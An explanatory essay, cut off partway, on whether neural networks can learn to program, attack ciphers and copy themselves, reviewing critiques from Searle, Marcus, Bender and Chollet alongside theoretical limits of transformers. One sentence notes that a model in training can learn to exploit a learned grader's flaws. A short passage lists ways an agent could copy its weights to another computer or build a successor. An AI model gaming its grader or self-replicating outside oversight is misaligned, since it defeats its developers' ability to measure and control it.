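# Can Neural Networks Learn to Write Programs, Break Ciphers and Copy Themselves?

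## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by running the network on examples and adjusting the weights after each error. Neural networks now translate text, recognise faces and write software, and cryptographers have trained them to attack ciphers, the procedures that scramble a message so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. How far networks can go in programming and codebreaking is still disputed, as is whether a network could copy itself.

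The doubt arises because training fits a function to examples, and a fitted function is usually only approximately right, while these tasks need exact answers. A photograph of a cat is still recognizable with a few wrong pixels, but a program with one wrong character may not run at all, and decrypting a well-encrypted message with one wrong bit in the key produces gibberish. Daniel Yellin wrote of software in *The Premature Obituary of Programming*, a 2023 viewpoint in Communications of the ACM: "A program cannot be almost right, it must be exactly right." He added that systems trained on existing code would fail on new machine architectures and programming frameworks, because code repositories would hold no examples of them. Yellin was writing about Codex and AlphaCode, two early code-writing networks, so his forecast needs testing against newer systems. The broader argument underlying it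 is that a network that imitates its examples cannot reason at all.

Exactness also helps the network, though, because a mechanical check (a verifier) can throw out bad answers. A wrong program fails its tests, and a wrong key yields gibberish. Yellin noted that Codex and AlphaCode generated many candidate programs and discarded the ones that gave wrong outputs on sample inputs. A network that is right one time in a hundred may therefore be useful if its answers are easy to check. Some programs are harder to check. Yellin's example is a program that updates the software on a set of servers wherever their configuration allows, which no short list of inputs and outputs describes.

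### Training by gradient descent

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input x by w to give its output. In this example, the task is to double numbers, but the training data contain only the input 3 and its correct output, 6.

Say w starts at 1. The output is 3, and the squared error is (3 − 6)² = 9. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves w a small step against the slope of the error, which is the rate at which the error changes with w. Here the slope is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 1 − 0.01 × (−18) = 1.18, the output becomes 3.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05.

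Each further step removes 18% of the remaining distance between w and 2, so after twenty steps w is about 1.98. The error hardly matters on the training example, where 3 × 1.98 rounds to 6, but on an input of 1,000 the output is about 1,981 instead of 2,000. The network therefore fails at what researchers call generalisation, which is success on inputs outside the training examples. More steps would fix this toy network, because only one value of w fits the example. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the same examples, and more steps may not lead to the setting that follows the intended rule.

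Large networks repeat the same kind of step with millions or billions of weights at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that they pass data through layers of connected nodes, and that training determines which features each layer detects. In an image network, the early layers may detect edges and the deeper ones faces. Most current general-purpose systems use the transformer, a design whose "attention" mechanism emphasizes the parts of the input that matter most for the output.

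### Language models, rewards and agents

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its training examples need no labels, because the correct prediction at any point in a document is whatever the author wrote next. Program code is also text, so a model can be trained on it in the same way. The objective at this stage is to match what people wrote, including their mistakes, so if most programmers make a certain error at a certain point, a model scores well by predicting that error.

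Developers usually train the model further afterwards, and one method uses rewards instead of matching. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the weight update makes well-scored answers more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a sorting program and two pass the tests. The update makes those two more likely, even if no human ever wrote either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a Chinese reasoning model, describes a rule-based grader for mathematics that checks whether the final answer equals the known one. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers trained a first version, R1-Zero, without human-written reasoning to copy. Its rewards came from fixed rules for matching answers, running code and checking the format. The developers avoided using a second neural network as the grader because a model in training can learn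 to exploit a learned grader's flaws.

Rewards also work on very small networks. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) rewarded small transformers for ending up with a sorted sequence, without prescribing the steps. So not every trained network merely copies its training text. But rewards can only reinforce attempts that a network actually makes, and a language model's first attempts depend heavily on the text it learned from.

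A model can also write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before it answers. This gives it more computation per question and a place to keep partial results. The *International AI Safety Report* credits systems that work this way with particularly large gains in mathematics, coding and science. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a code interpreter, and reads each result before it acts again. An agent asked for a sorting program can write one, run it, read the error message and fix the bug. When it succeeds, the model, interpreter and tests have all contributed, and it may be hard to say how much of the success is due to the network alone.

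### Writing a program and imitating one

"Learning to program" has two meanings, and people often quote results about one as if they settled the other. Kant (2018), in *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, explains the difference using two black boxes that each receive a description of a program, perhaps as pairs of inputs and outputs. In program synthesis, the box returns a program that anyone can read. In program induction, it keeps its workings hidden and returns an output for each new input. In Kant's illustration, Alice shows Bob the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81), and Bob then answers 100 for 10. Alice can keep testing him with larger and more unusual numbers, but she can never be certain that he has the rule. If Bob says "P(x) = x²", she can stop testing. *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) criticizes the competing definitions in the literature, but this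 report uses Kant's.

Sorting three numbers shows both. A synthesis system might write a program that compares the first two numbers and swaps them if they are out of order, does the same with the last two, then repeats the first step. Three different numbers can arrive in only six orders, so a person can check every case by hand. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, set a system named AlphaDev nearly the same task, in the low-level instructions that a processor executes. AlphaDev used a neural network to guide a search, adding one instruction at a time. Its reward depended on whether the program sorted a set of test sequences and on how short or fast the program was. It found a program for three numbers with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human benchmark, and the LLVM project added AlphaDev's short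 sorting routines to its standard C++ library. One wrong instruction could have invalidated the whole program, but the network's guesses did not have to be exact because the search and the tests caught the bad ones.

An induction system receives 9, 4, 7 and outputs 4, 7, 9 without producing a program to inspect, so its failures can be easy to miss. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained a transformer to sort four numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9,999. The model reached perfect accuracy on lists drawn the same way, but sorted poorly when the numbers shared their first three digits or all had different lengths, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920. The lengths may have caused trouble because only about one in 57,000 random lists has four different lengths. Perfect accuracy on random lists is therefore very little evidence that the model can sort these unusual lists.

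Tomas Petricek's essay *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (2020) argues that running a trained network is much like running ordinary code, since both are sequences of instructions, but that people build, understand and verify the two differently. *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of network on 205 text-editing tasks from real Excel spreadsheets, such as turning "January" into "jan". The synthesis network saw a few examples and wrote a short program. The system then ran the program on those same examples and, if it failed, searched for another. The induction network produced the new outputs directly, so it had no program to check. The best synthesis model solved 92% of the tasks and beat a comparable induction model, although Devlin and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on how one scores the answers. A program that fits every given example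 can still go wrong on the next input.

Researchers can sometimes get from induction back to synthesis. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a four-line program extracted from a one-layer transformer that had learned to sort numbers from 0 to 150. The program finds numbers slightly larger than the current one and outputs the nearest. It is readable but not quite faithful to the network. It sorted 90% of lists correctly, while a pruned version of the network sorted 95%.

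There is also a theoretical objection to program synthesis in general. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in Communications of the ACM, points out that even simple formal versions of the problem are PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists generally expect the running time for such problems to grow exponentially with the size of the specification. The column concludes that language models will not make programming obsolete. But the theorem concerns a method that must handle every specification correctly. Human programmers write working programs without such a method, so the theorem does not rule out networks doing the same.

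### Ciphers, keys and rounds

The oldest textbook cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, called the key. With key 3, HELLO becomes KHOOR, and anyone who knows the key can shift the letters back. There are only 25 useful keys, so an attacker can try them all.

A subtler attack starts with letter counts. In random text, each letter makes up about 4% of the total. In English, E makes up around 12%, and after a shift of 3, H does instead. A procedure that detects these uneven counts is a distinguisher, meaning it can tell the cipher's output from random data better than chance without knowing the key. The next step is key recovery. If H is the most common letter, it probably stands for E, which would make the key 3, and a trial decryption can check this.

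Modern block ciphers are designed to leave no such trace. They scramble a fixed-size block of bits by repeating a simple operation, and each repetition is called a round. Speck32/64, a small cipher that researchers at the US National Security Agency published in 2013, works on 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key. Each round rotates bits, adds one half of the block to the other and mixes in a round key derived from the main key. A single round hides little, but the full cipher has 22. Trying all 2⁶⁴ keys at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Cryptanalysis is the search for a faster method, and it normally starts with a round-reduced version of the cipher, which runs fewer rounds.

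A distinguisher for eight rounds can help an attacker who holds the output of nine. The attacker guesses the ninth round key, undoes that round and passes the result to the distinguisher. If the guess is right, the result is true eight-round output and tends to score as non-random. Wrong guesses tend to score lower. Aron Gohr built an attack on this principle in 2019 with a neural network as the distinguisher. According to *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025), he attacked 11 rounds of Speck32/64 using an 8-round distinguisher and a statistical search to choose the key guesses. Eleven rounds is half the cipher, so the attack did not break the full version. Still, it weakens the doubt about exactness, because the network only had to be right more often than chance over many samples, while conventional code did the exact part.

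### One question in three parts

"Clone itself" could mean several things. A network could output its own weights, much like a quine, which is a program that prints its own source code without reading it from a file. It could also train another network to behave as it does. An agent could copy its weight file to another computer and start it there, or it could build a successor.

For copying, as for programs and ciphers, "can a network do it?" runs together three questions:

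- Can a network represent the solution? That is, do weights exist that would carry it out?
- Can training find those weights, starting from random ones and given a realistic number of examples?
- Does the trained system use the solution on new cases, including cases unlike its training data?

A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. Kant similarly distinguishes what a model can express from what it can learn. His example is the Neural Turing Machine, a network with an external memory. Given enough memory and time, it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, but it proved hard to train even on elementary tasks.

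One experiment on sorting shows the difference between all three. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. A single layer can sort if it is wide enough, so representation was not in doubt. Training also succeeded. The networks reached perfect accuracy on lists of 16, but they did so in two different ways, depending on their random starting weights. Some relied on the attention mechanism in both layers, and their accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers removed the second layer's attention. Others did not use the second layer's attention, and removing it did not lower their accuracy.

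On lists of 16, the two groups' scores were indistinguishable. On longer lists, the networks that used both attention layers still sorted almost perfectly, while those that used one failed. Gatmiry and colleagues trace much of the difference to numbers that lie close together, which are rare in short lists and unavoidable in long ones. The networks that used one layer could not sort a shuffled run of consecutive numbers even in a short list.

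Which kind emerged depended partly on chance and was easy to influence. In one set of 100 networks, 26 used both layers. When the second layer's starting weights were slightly larger, at a scale of 0.013 against 0.010 for the first, all 100 did. The more elaborate solution was not always better. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that used one attention layer coped better with longer lists.

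## The argument that imitation cannot reach reasoning

The case against networks as programmers or codebreakers usually runs in four steps:

1. Training rewards a network only for agreeing with its examples.
2. A network can agree with its examples without having the rule that produced them.
3. Programming and cryptanalysis require the rule, because new cases differ from old ones and an answer that is nearly right still fails.
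4. Networks trained this way therefore have a ceiling, and programming and cryptanalysis lie above it.

The steps in this argument come from philosophers, linguists and computer scientists, who have different concerns and don't all draw the same conclusion. Some predict a failure, for instance that no trained network will turn a description into working software. A network that did so would refute that prediction. Others claim that a network understands nothing, which could be true even if its software worked perfectly.

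### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding predates the networks in dispute. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burned and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained general information about restaurants, and supporters concluded that the programs literally understood the story.

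Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the symbols as a story, questions about it and his answers. Searle stipulates that his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, although he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

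According to the systems reply, the man is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender can respond that the man's head now holds two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle objects that the English system knows the story is about hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

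Searle says his critics beg the question by assuming that the system understands, which is partly fair. But his own step from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing in the man understands" is also open to doubt. People's brains work out distances from the images in their two eyes, and nobody can report how. So the man's ignorance of Chinese may not settle whether something in him understands it.

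Whichever side of that dispute is right, the Chinese room doesn't establish a limit on what a program can do. Suppose the rule book describes an attack on a cipher, and the man follows it without knowing what a cipher is. If the symbols he hands back are the key, it will still decrypt the messages. Searle had no objection to weak AI, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that computers merely simulate thought but the simulation is useful. His argument also covers any program, whether a person wrote the rules or training produced them, so it doesn't depend on imitation.

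Searle's argument assumes that the machine passes every test, so no test score could count against it. Some critics reply that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour and should judge machines the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding consists of, not how anyone detects it. A convincing theory of how brains produce understanding could refute him if it showed that the right computation is sufficient, but no such theory has won general agreement. Searle thinks that a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's in order to understand.

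### Fitting the examples without the rule

A very small experiment gives the clearest case of a network that fits its examples without learning the rule. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) describes networks he trained in 1997 to return whatever number they received, such as 12 for 12. The numbers were in binary, with one input and one output per digit, and he trained the networks only on even numbers. They learned their examples and correctly returned some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on all the odd ones. For 15, for example, they returned 14.

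Gradient descent explains why. Every even number ends in 0 in binary (14 is 1110, while 15 is 1111), so the last input was 0 throughout training. The slope for a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on the last input had a slope of zero and never changed. The correct last output was also always 0, and the networks learned to produce 0 there whatever the input. "Copy every digit, but always end in 0" fits the even numbers as well as "copy every digit" does, so the examples alone can't show which rule the experimenter had in mind.

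Marcus found that extra units and extra layers didn't help. A design that reused the same weights for every digit would help, because whatever it learned about one digit would also apply to the last digit. Image networks already reuse weights in a similar way, so they can recognise an object that has moved to another part of the picture. Marcus accepts this but says the fix is not general. So the experiment shows that these networks learned the wrong rule from these examples, but not that training on examples always has this result.

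His general claim is that networks interpolate between their examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them. Critics doubt that the distinction means much when each example consists of many numbers. If 1,000 random examples each consist of a single number, a new number from the same source will fall within their range about 99.8% of the time. If each example has 10,000 independent numbers, the chance that a new example falls within range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of 10,000, or about two in a billion. Almost every new case is then an extrapolation, including the easy ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), by Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun, makes this argument using a stricter definition of "between" that makes interpolation even rarer.

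Marcus's side can reasonably answer that real data are not independent numbers. Photographs take up a tiny, curved part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and interpolation could mean moving along that part. But nobody can specify the equivalent region for Java programs or cipher attacks. If critics decide that a program was "inside the training space" only after a network has written it, their claim predicts nothing. The odd-number test is good evidence because Marcus set the boundary beforehand. If a network repeatedly succeeded beyond a boundary set this way, that would be evidence against him.

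### A model that has read Java but never run it

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to code in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends. They argue that a model that receives only text has no access to whatever lies outside the language. In their example, developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a public store of software, for as long as they like. The training data includes no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The developers then ask the model to run a program and give its output. Bender and Koller consider this test unfair because nothing in the training data connects the code with what it does.

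Unlike Searle's claim, this one has consequences for behaviour. Its obvious weak point, which Bender and Koller discuss, is that public code contains tests, such as a check that add(2, 3) equals 5. They accept that a system could conceivably learn some meaning from these tests, but say that its developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, and that it would then be learning from more than form.

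That requirement looks too strong. A language model has to predict the 5 in that line just as it predicts every other character, without a developer pointing it out. The simplest way to predict a program's output may be to compute it. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999. A network could store a separate sum for each pair, or it could store the 200 facts needed to add two digits with or without a carry and use them four times per sum. A network with limited space and varied examples would therefore tend to learn the carry rule.

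Training may still not find that rule. Marcus's networks learned a wrong one, and some of the small sorting networks described earlier scored perfectly in training and then failed on longer lists. A model can also perform well using shortcuts that work for common inputs. One way to check whether it has learned the rule is to use a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the values a program would hold as it ran from the network's internal activity. If a model trained on code text alone tracks those values and uses them on unfamiliar programs, that would count against Bender and Koller's claim, though Searle could accept the result without changing his mind.

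Current models also get much more information than Bender and Koller's imaginary model did. Their training text includes tutorials, error messages and printed results alongside the code, and an agent can run a program and observe its behavior. Even if Bender and Koller are right that a model cannot learn meaning from form alone, their example has little bearing on a model with an interpreter. Bender remains a critic, and in *The AI Con* (2025) she and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe chatbots as machines that extrude synthetic text.

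### Why programming seemed out of reach

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in *The limitations of deep learning* (Keras Blog, May 2017) that a network is a chain of smooth geometric transformations, like the movements that uncrumple a ball of paper. It can learn a task only if a smooth transformation from inputs to outputs exists and the training examples cover the inputs densely. He thought that most programs fail these conditions. For most tasks, he argued, either no network of practical size would work, or training might not find one that did.

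His example was a set of perhaps millions of product descriptions, each paired with the source code engineers had written for it. Even with this data, he wrote, nobody could train a network to read a description and produce the codebase. Programming, long-term planning and the scientific method were out of reach "no matter how much data you throw at them". He argued that a network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed in one or a few attempts.

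The argument from smoothness has two problems. A smooth curve can be very steep, so a network can closely approximate an abrupt yes-or-no decision, and rounding its output makes the decision exact. Also, a network that writes programs assigns scores to possible pieces of text, from which the system picks one at a time. An ordinary computer then runs the finished program exactly, so the network doesn't have to imitate the program's behaviour smoothly. Marcus conceded more than Chollet on this point. He granted that networks can in principle represent any finite deterministic mapping if data are unlimited, and said the difficulty lies in learning from the limited data that exist.

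The prediction has not held up well. In 2025, AI reasoning systems scored 100% at the International Collegiate Programming Contest and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report both results in *ARC Prize 2025*. The programming contest's problems are much smaller than a commercial codebase, so they don't match Chollet's 2017 example, but they do require programming, which he had said was entirely out of reach.

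Chollet has a partial defence. He was writing about networks that map inputs straight to outputs, and newer systems write out intermediate steps and often check them. At the end of the 2017 post he even suggested that computer programs would be a good medium for abstract reasoning. He still holds a version of this view. According to The Decoder, he regards deep learning as excellent at quick pattern recognition but limited to statistical correlations, and he wants to combine it with symbolic reasoning. A language model that writes a program and runs it already combines the two to some degree. His defence therefore supports only a claim about networks working alone, not one about what networks can do with tools.

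Walid Saba, a researcher at Northeastern University, goes further and argues in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM, that nobody can ever automate programming. He relies on the halting problem, the proven fact that no general method can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Saba argues that an AI that writes an algorithm must test it, but that the test might run forever, and so might a further program that checks the test.

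In practice, developers set a time limit, such as ten seconds, and reject any program that exceeds it. This sometimes rejects a correct but slow program. As with the PSPACE result, the theoretical limit applies to human programmers too. Saba's argument also doesn't depend on imitation. If it worked, it would rule out every automatic programmer, including one built on the symbolic reasoning he recommends.

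### Rewards in place of examples

The claim that training rewards only agreement with examples fairly describes a language model's first stage of training, but not later training with a verifier, which rewards programs for passing tests and rejects programs that are nearly right. The argument from imitation therefore doesn't apply as it stands to most current reasoning models.

A defender of the argument can reply that rewards help only if the model already succeeds sometimes. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success, and training can build on that. If it succeeds once in a billion attempts, it will almost never receive a reward. On this view, the examples still set the limit, because the model's first attempts depend on what it learned from them.

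The reply is stronger for codebreaking than for programming. A program can pass six tests out of ten, and that partial score can guide the next attempt. A trial decryption with a strong cipher produces no partial score, because one wrong bit in the key spoils the result as thoroughly as thirty do. A network that guessed 64-bit keys would have a perfect verifier but learn nothing from it. To learn, it would need a graded signal, such as the slight statistical traces left by a cipher with fewer rounds.

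Chollet and colleagues argue for a much more moderate limit than the 2017 post did. They write that existing methods can reliably automate a kind of task if the training text covers the relevant knowledge well and the task gives feedback that a machine can verify. Much ordinary programming meets both conditions, and so do parts of cryptanalysis. They think AI reasoning is tied to a model's knowledge in a way that human reasoning is not, and that separating the two will take new ideas. Their view would be wrong if systems regularly succeeded on tasks where the training text contained little relevant knowledge.

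Their report also describes a result that fits poorly with the older claim about dense examples. CompressARC, a network by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights. For each small visual puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solved only 20% of an evaluation set, but Chollet's 2017 account gives little reason to expect any success from so few examples.

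### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) separates skill at a task from intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere, but a chess program need not have any such abilities. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself is to acquire a broad range of skills.

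By this standard, even an excellent programming network might not be intelligent. Many benchmark results therefore don't count against Chollet's view, which can make him seem to be changing the test after machines pass it. He answers that this complaint confuses the system's skill with the intelligence of the people who built it. He also accepts that skill is the right measure when the task is the goal. Whether a network can write working software or recover a key is a question about skill. Efficiency matters when the software or the cipher is unlike anything in the training data.

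His distinction would be hard to test without a measure of efficiency, so he built one. In ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, which is meant to make preparation useless. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence, an objection that applies to good and bad scores alike.

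Other critics have treated low ARC scores as support for the argument about imitation. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the puzzles' "persistent difficulty" for large networks, and Marcus's view that learning from data needs an added compositional structure. The underlying complaint is that a network's design doesn't guarantee systematicity, and that engineers have to add techniques that encourage it. Systematicity is roughly the ability to apply a known relation to new things, as anyone who understands "Ann taught Ben" also understands "Ben taught Ann". The complaint may be true, but it is much weaker than the claim that networks can't reason, because a network can still learn to reason if its training happens to go well.

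Chollet was still making the argument strongly when the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The new version consists of simple video games without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, he said that models were lost in these games because they relied on "memorization and retrieval". He said they had more knowledge than people but very little ability to recombine it in new situations. His report in January had credited reasoning systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to handle novelty, so he was describing a severe weakness rather than a total absence.

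Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in April that even the top models scored below 1%, and that Chollet would regard any rapid improvement as real progress towards artificial general intelligence. Such an improvement would count against him, or at least against the idea that progress had stalled.

He attached two qualifications. The games are so much simpler than the world that even a near-perfect score would not mean human-level ability. And a system would have to solve them "the right way", without brute force or practice on millions of similar games. A high score alone couldn't show whether it had done so, because that depends on what it had practised beforehand.

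## What mathematics says networks can compute

Chollet argued in 2017, in part, that for most programming tasks no network of practical size would work, whatever its weights. Mathematicians can check such a claim for a given task without training a network. They can refute it by writing down suitable weights or proving that such weights exist, or support it by proving that no weights work.

If a proof shows that no weights let a network perform a task, no amount of data will help. A proof that such weights exist doesn't show that the network can learn the task, because training may never find them. In an extreme case from codebreaking, for any secret key there is a network that "breaks" the cipher by ignoring its input and always outputting that key, but nobody could build it without already knowing the key.

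### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem is the best-known result about what networks can represent. A network with a single layer of units between its inputs and its output can approximate any continuous function with a fixed number of inputs, each within a bounded range. If the layer is wide enough, the error stays within any chosen limit, such as 0.001, over the whole range.

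The case with one input shows why. A unit can produce a steep step from 0 to 1. Subtracting a later step from an earlier one leaves a block that is high over a short interval and zero everywhere else. Enough narrow blocks of the right heights, placed side by side like the bars of a chart, will closely follow any continuous curve.

This is close to storing the function in a table, so the theorem has little bearing on programs. A table for a function of 64 bits needs 2⁶⁴ rows. Many functions need far fewer units than that, but the theorem guarantees only that some width is enough. Input length is a bigger problem. A short sorting program works on ten numbers or ten million, but the theorem provides a separate network for each list length.

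### Recurrent networks and Turing machines

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, using the same weights at every step and feeding its internal numbers back into itself, so it can take inputs of any length. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Turing machines can compute anything that a conventional program can, so for every sorting routine, compiler or cipher attack that anyone could write, some recurrent network can do the same computation.

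*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) outlines the main trick, storing a whole stack of symbols in one unit as a base-4 fraction. A stack is a pile in which only the top item is accessible. Two stacks can replace a machine's tape. One holds everything to the left of the machine's position and the other holds the rest, so the machine moves along the tape by moving a symbol from one stack to the other.

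Suppose the base-4 digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 then becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. To remove the top symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which leaves 7/16, the code for 0, 1. To add a symbol, it divides by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. It can read the top symbol without error, because the fraction is below 1/2 if that symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1.

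However, each symbol takes up two more bits of the fraction, so a 64-bit number can hold at most 32 symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag's proof needs unlimited precision and unlimited running time, and *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) cautions that this is very different from how people use networks in practice. Without these assumptions, networks can compute much less. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that a simple recurrent network with fixed precision and a fixed amount of work per symbol can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states.

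Recurrent networks can go beyond Turing machines if their weights have unlimited precision, meaning they can be any real numbers, including those with endless digits that follow no rule. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) also credits this result to Siegelmann and Sontag. One such weight could hold an infinite list of answers in its digits, but nobody could build or store it.

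### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer processes all the positions in its input at the same time, through a fixed number of layers. A longer input increases the work within each layer but doesn't add layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this limits a transformer that answers in one pass to a class of problems called TC⁰.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of simple counting gates can solve within certain limits. Each gate takes in some bits and outputs one. For example, a gate might output 1 if at least four of its six inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube, but the longest chain of gates from input to output must stay the same length. TC⁰ includes adding or multiplying a long list of integers, but probably not solving systems of linear equations.

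The proof assumes that precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to number the positions (20 bits for a million positions). *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond anything practical. Real networks have fixed precision, which limits them further on very long inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), fixed precision reduces transformers to a class without counting gates, where they cannot decide whether most of the input bits are 1.

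Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If so, there is a tradeoff, because parallel processing also makes it practical to train networks on a massive scale.

### Five cups in a single pass

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and the puzzle is to find their final order after a long list of swaps between given positions. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) discuss the same puzzle with balls in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*. They point out that it also appears in Python code that swaps the items in a list, so a network that can't do the puzzle can't reliably predict what such code does.

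With two cups, the final arrangement depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which counting gates can work out. With three or more, the order of the swaps matters too. If the cups start as ABC, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives BCA, but reversing the order of those swaps gives CAB. For three or four cups, the puzzle can still be broken into a few stages of counting, so it stays within TC⁰, but this method fails with five.

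David Barrington's 1989 work shows that the five-cup puzzle is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, because every other problem in the class can be translated into it. NC¹ circuits have gates with only a few inputs each, but the chain of gates can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Such a circuit can solve the puzzle by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then combining those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds, and a million swaps in about 20.

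So if TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length. Most researchers believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues note that nobody has even proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

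Even if the conjecture is true, it may not matter much for lists of ordinary length. It implies that the number of layers must grow with the list, but *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that it doesn't establish how fast. The pairing method suggests that slow growth is enough. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer network could handle a million swaps. When a large model fails on 30 swaps, the more likely explanation is that it didn't learn this method in training.

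*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) gives a bound that doesn't depend on any conjecture. It concerns a different task, in which the network follows a chain of lookups and each result determines the next one. A transformer with L layers fails at a chain of L lookups if its width (the number of attention heads × the size of its internal vectors × the bits of precision) is at most n to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where n is the input length. For two layers, that power is 1/256. Even for a width of 2, the bound applies only if n is at least 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits, so the theorem is an advance in mathematics but doesn't limit any transformer that anyone would build.

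### Writing down the order after each swap

The puzzle becomes much easier if the network can write out a chain of thought:

| Positions swapped | Order written down |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next swap. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, however long the list of swaps is.

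Finding the right swap is harder. After writing 700 orders, the network must attend to swap 701 and ignore the others. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, constructed weights that do this by counting the steps the network has written and matching the count to a position in the input. Their construction can run any finite automaton, including the cup puzzle, with about one written step per input symbol. It never makes a mistake, but a trained network might. If a network got each step right 99.9% of the time, it would complete 1,000 swaps without an error only about 37% of the time.

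The same idea works for a Turing machine. The network simulates each step of the machine in one written step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time it was there.

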